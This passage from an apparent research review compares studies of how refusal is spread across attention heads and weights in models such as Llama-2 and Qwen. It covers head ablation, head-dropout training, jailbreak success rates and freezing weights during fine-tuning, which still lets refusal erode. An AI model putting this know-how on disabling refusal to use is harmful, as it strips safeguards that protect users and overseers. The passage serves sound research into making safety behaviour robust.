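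Counting harmful answers became a less reliable way to measure the loss of refusal once many heads had been removed. After 200 ablations, 46% of the older Qwen model's answers began by claiming not to understand the request, up from 4% after 100. Such answers count as harmless even though the model has not recovered its ability to refuse.

The new training method gave each head a 50% chance of being turned off whenever the model learned from a refusal, so the model couldn't depend on any one head. It doubled the output of the remaining heads to keep the average size the same. Huang and colleagues trained the model on 256 harmful requests with its own responses, and on ordinary instructions for which all the heads stayed on.

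After this training, harmful answers became more common much more slowly as heads were removed. Before training, four automated jailbreak attacks succeeded on 38% to 100% of requests. Afterward they succeeded on at most 2% in Llama-2, Llama-3 and the older Qwen model, and on 1% to 21% in Qwen2. Over-refusal changed by no more than 2.5 points, and MMLU accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points.

This is the most encouraging result for the idea that a wider footprint is more robust, since the same models did better under both head ablation and jailbreaks. But Huang and colleagues compared the retrained models only with the originals, which lacked the extra safety training. Fine-tuning on the same data with every head switched on could also have reduced jailbreak success. They also recomputed the refusal direction and the head scores after training, which is another possible cause of the slower rise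 under ablation. If the new scores identified important heads less accurately, refusal would seem more widely spread than it was.

### Freezing two thirds of the weights

Fine-tuning changes weights instead of removing them, and even harmless training data can weaken refusal. In 2024, Wei and colleagues tested whether protecting the most important safety weights would prevent this. They froze the weights with the highest refusal scores in Llama-2-7B-chat and fine-tuned the others on ordinary instructions. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model then failed to refuse.

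| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped preserve refusal when there were only 10 training examples. With 100 examples, a model with 67% of its weights frozen still failed to refuse 89% of harmful requests, even though removing just 3% of the weights had earlier ended most refusals. Knowing which weights refusal depends on is therefore not enough to protect it.

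Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new paths around the frozen weights. It could also change the inputs those weights receive, so that the same weights no longer produce a refusal. Both are possible because a third of the model, more than 2 billion weights, could still change. The experiments with rank-1 updates showed that training can change whether a model refuses by adjusting far fewer numbers than that.

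Kim and colleagues later found that freezing protected refusal better than it had in Wei and colleagues' experiments, especially when they froze rotated coefficients, but they used a different training task and test. How well freezing protects refusal therefore depends on the fine-tuning, the coordinates and the number of weights frozen.

### Does any count predict robustness?

Labunets ran the best-controlled test of what changes the footprint, varying the refusal openings while keeping the starting model and the questions fixed. The result supports a causal effect on stable rank in one small model. The comparison between LAT and embedding training also supports a causal effect, since the disturbances entered at different places and only LAT concentrated the variance in two components, but it covers only one model of each type. The evidence for head dropout does not separate the effect of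 dropout from that of extra training, and the differences between OLMo checkpoints are only correlated with training stage.

None of the counts has predicted robustness consistently. Stable rank seems to predict it across the three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat when each is tested by ablating its own direction. The version with embedding training had the highest stable rank and refused most often after ablation, while the LAT version had the lowest stable rank and refused least often. When the LAT model's direction is ablated from all three, the LAT model is the most robust and the original the least, so robustness no longer follows stable rank. The differences in stable rank are also small, and three models are too few to establish a pattern.

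Counts of heads have predicted robustness better so far, since head dropout improved resistance to both ablation and jailbreaks. But Gemma's SFT and ORPO versions differed greatly in their resistance to jailbreaks, even though their effects were similarly widespread across components. None of these studies tested whether head dropout or varied openings protect refusal during later fine-tuning, where freezing most of the important weights failed to protect it.

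A stronger test would start from one model and train several versions that differ only in how widely they spread refusal. Researchers would match the versions on refusal rate and general ability, then test each against direction ablation, head ablation, jailbreaks and benign fine-tuning. They would also have to search each version for the direction and the set of heads whose ablation reduces refusal most. Otherwise, a version could appear robust only because the ablations missed the parts its refusals depend on.
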